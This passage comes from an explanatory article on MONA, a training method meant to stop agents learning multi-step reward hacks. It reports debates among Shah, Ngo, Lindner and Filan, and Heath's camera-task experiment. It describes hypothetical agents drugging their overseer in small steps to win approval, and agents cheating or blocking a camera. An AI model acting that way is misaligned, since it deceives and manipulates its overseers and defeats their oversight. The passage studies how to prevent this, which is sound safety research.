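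By the end they broadly agreed on where they differed. Shah thought that people can often judge an action without estimating its consequences, and expected overseers to be more capable than the agents they train, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Ngo expected that any approval good enough to train a highly capable agent would have to be based on predicted outcomes, in which case it would be easier to look at the actual outcomes.

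### Lindner's answer and a later test

Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner in the 2025 interview. Lindner agreed that a policy with a harmful long-term plan could be the best one even under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Training changes a policy in small steps. Each step towards the plan would have to look better to the overseer than the alternatives, but the early steps of a reward hack usually just look strange.

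Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic story about an agent that makes chemicals and accidentally produces one that makes the overseer slightly woozy and more generous. The overseer foresees giving a high rating later, takes this as a good sign, and approves now. The agent could then move in small steps to stronger and stronger drugs. Lindner answered that in this story the future reward influences the approval, which a designer has to prevent.

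They agreed that an overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward is safe, and so is one who foresees it and understands how the agent will get it. The danger comes from an overseer who can predict the high reward but doesn't see that the agent will get it by bad means. Lindner considered this unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but possible for a prediction market.

The experiments on MONA mostly used approval that was reasonably good by design. In the camera task, Heath tried to learn approval from data. He trained one simple model to predict whether the agent would do the intended task and another to predict whether it would cheat, then used the difference between the two predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes.

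That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath mostly trained one agent per setting. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Longer training could produce a capable agent that doesn't cheat, or one that learns to block the camera.
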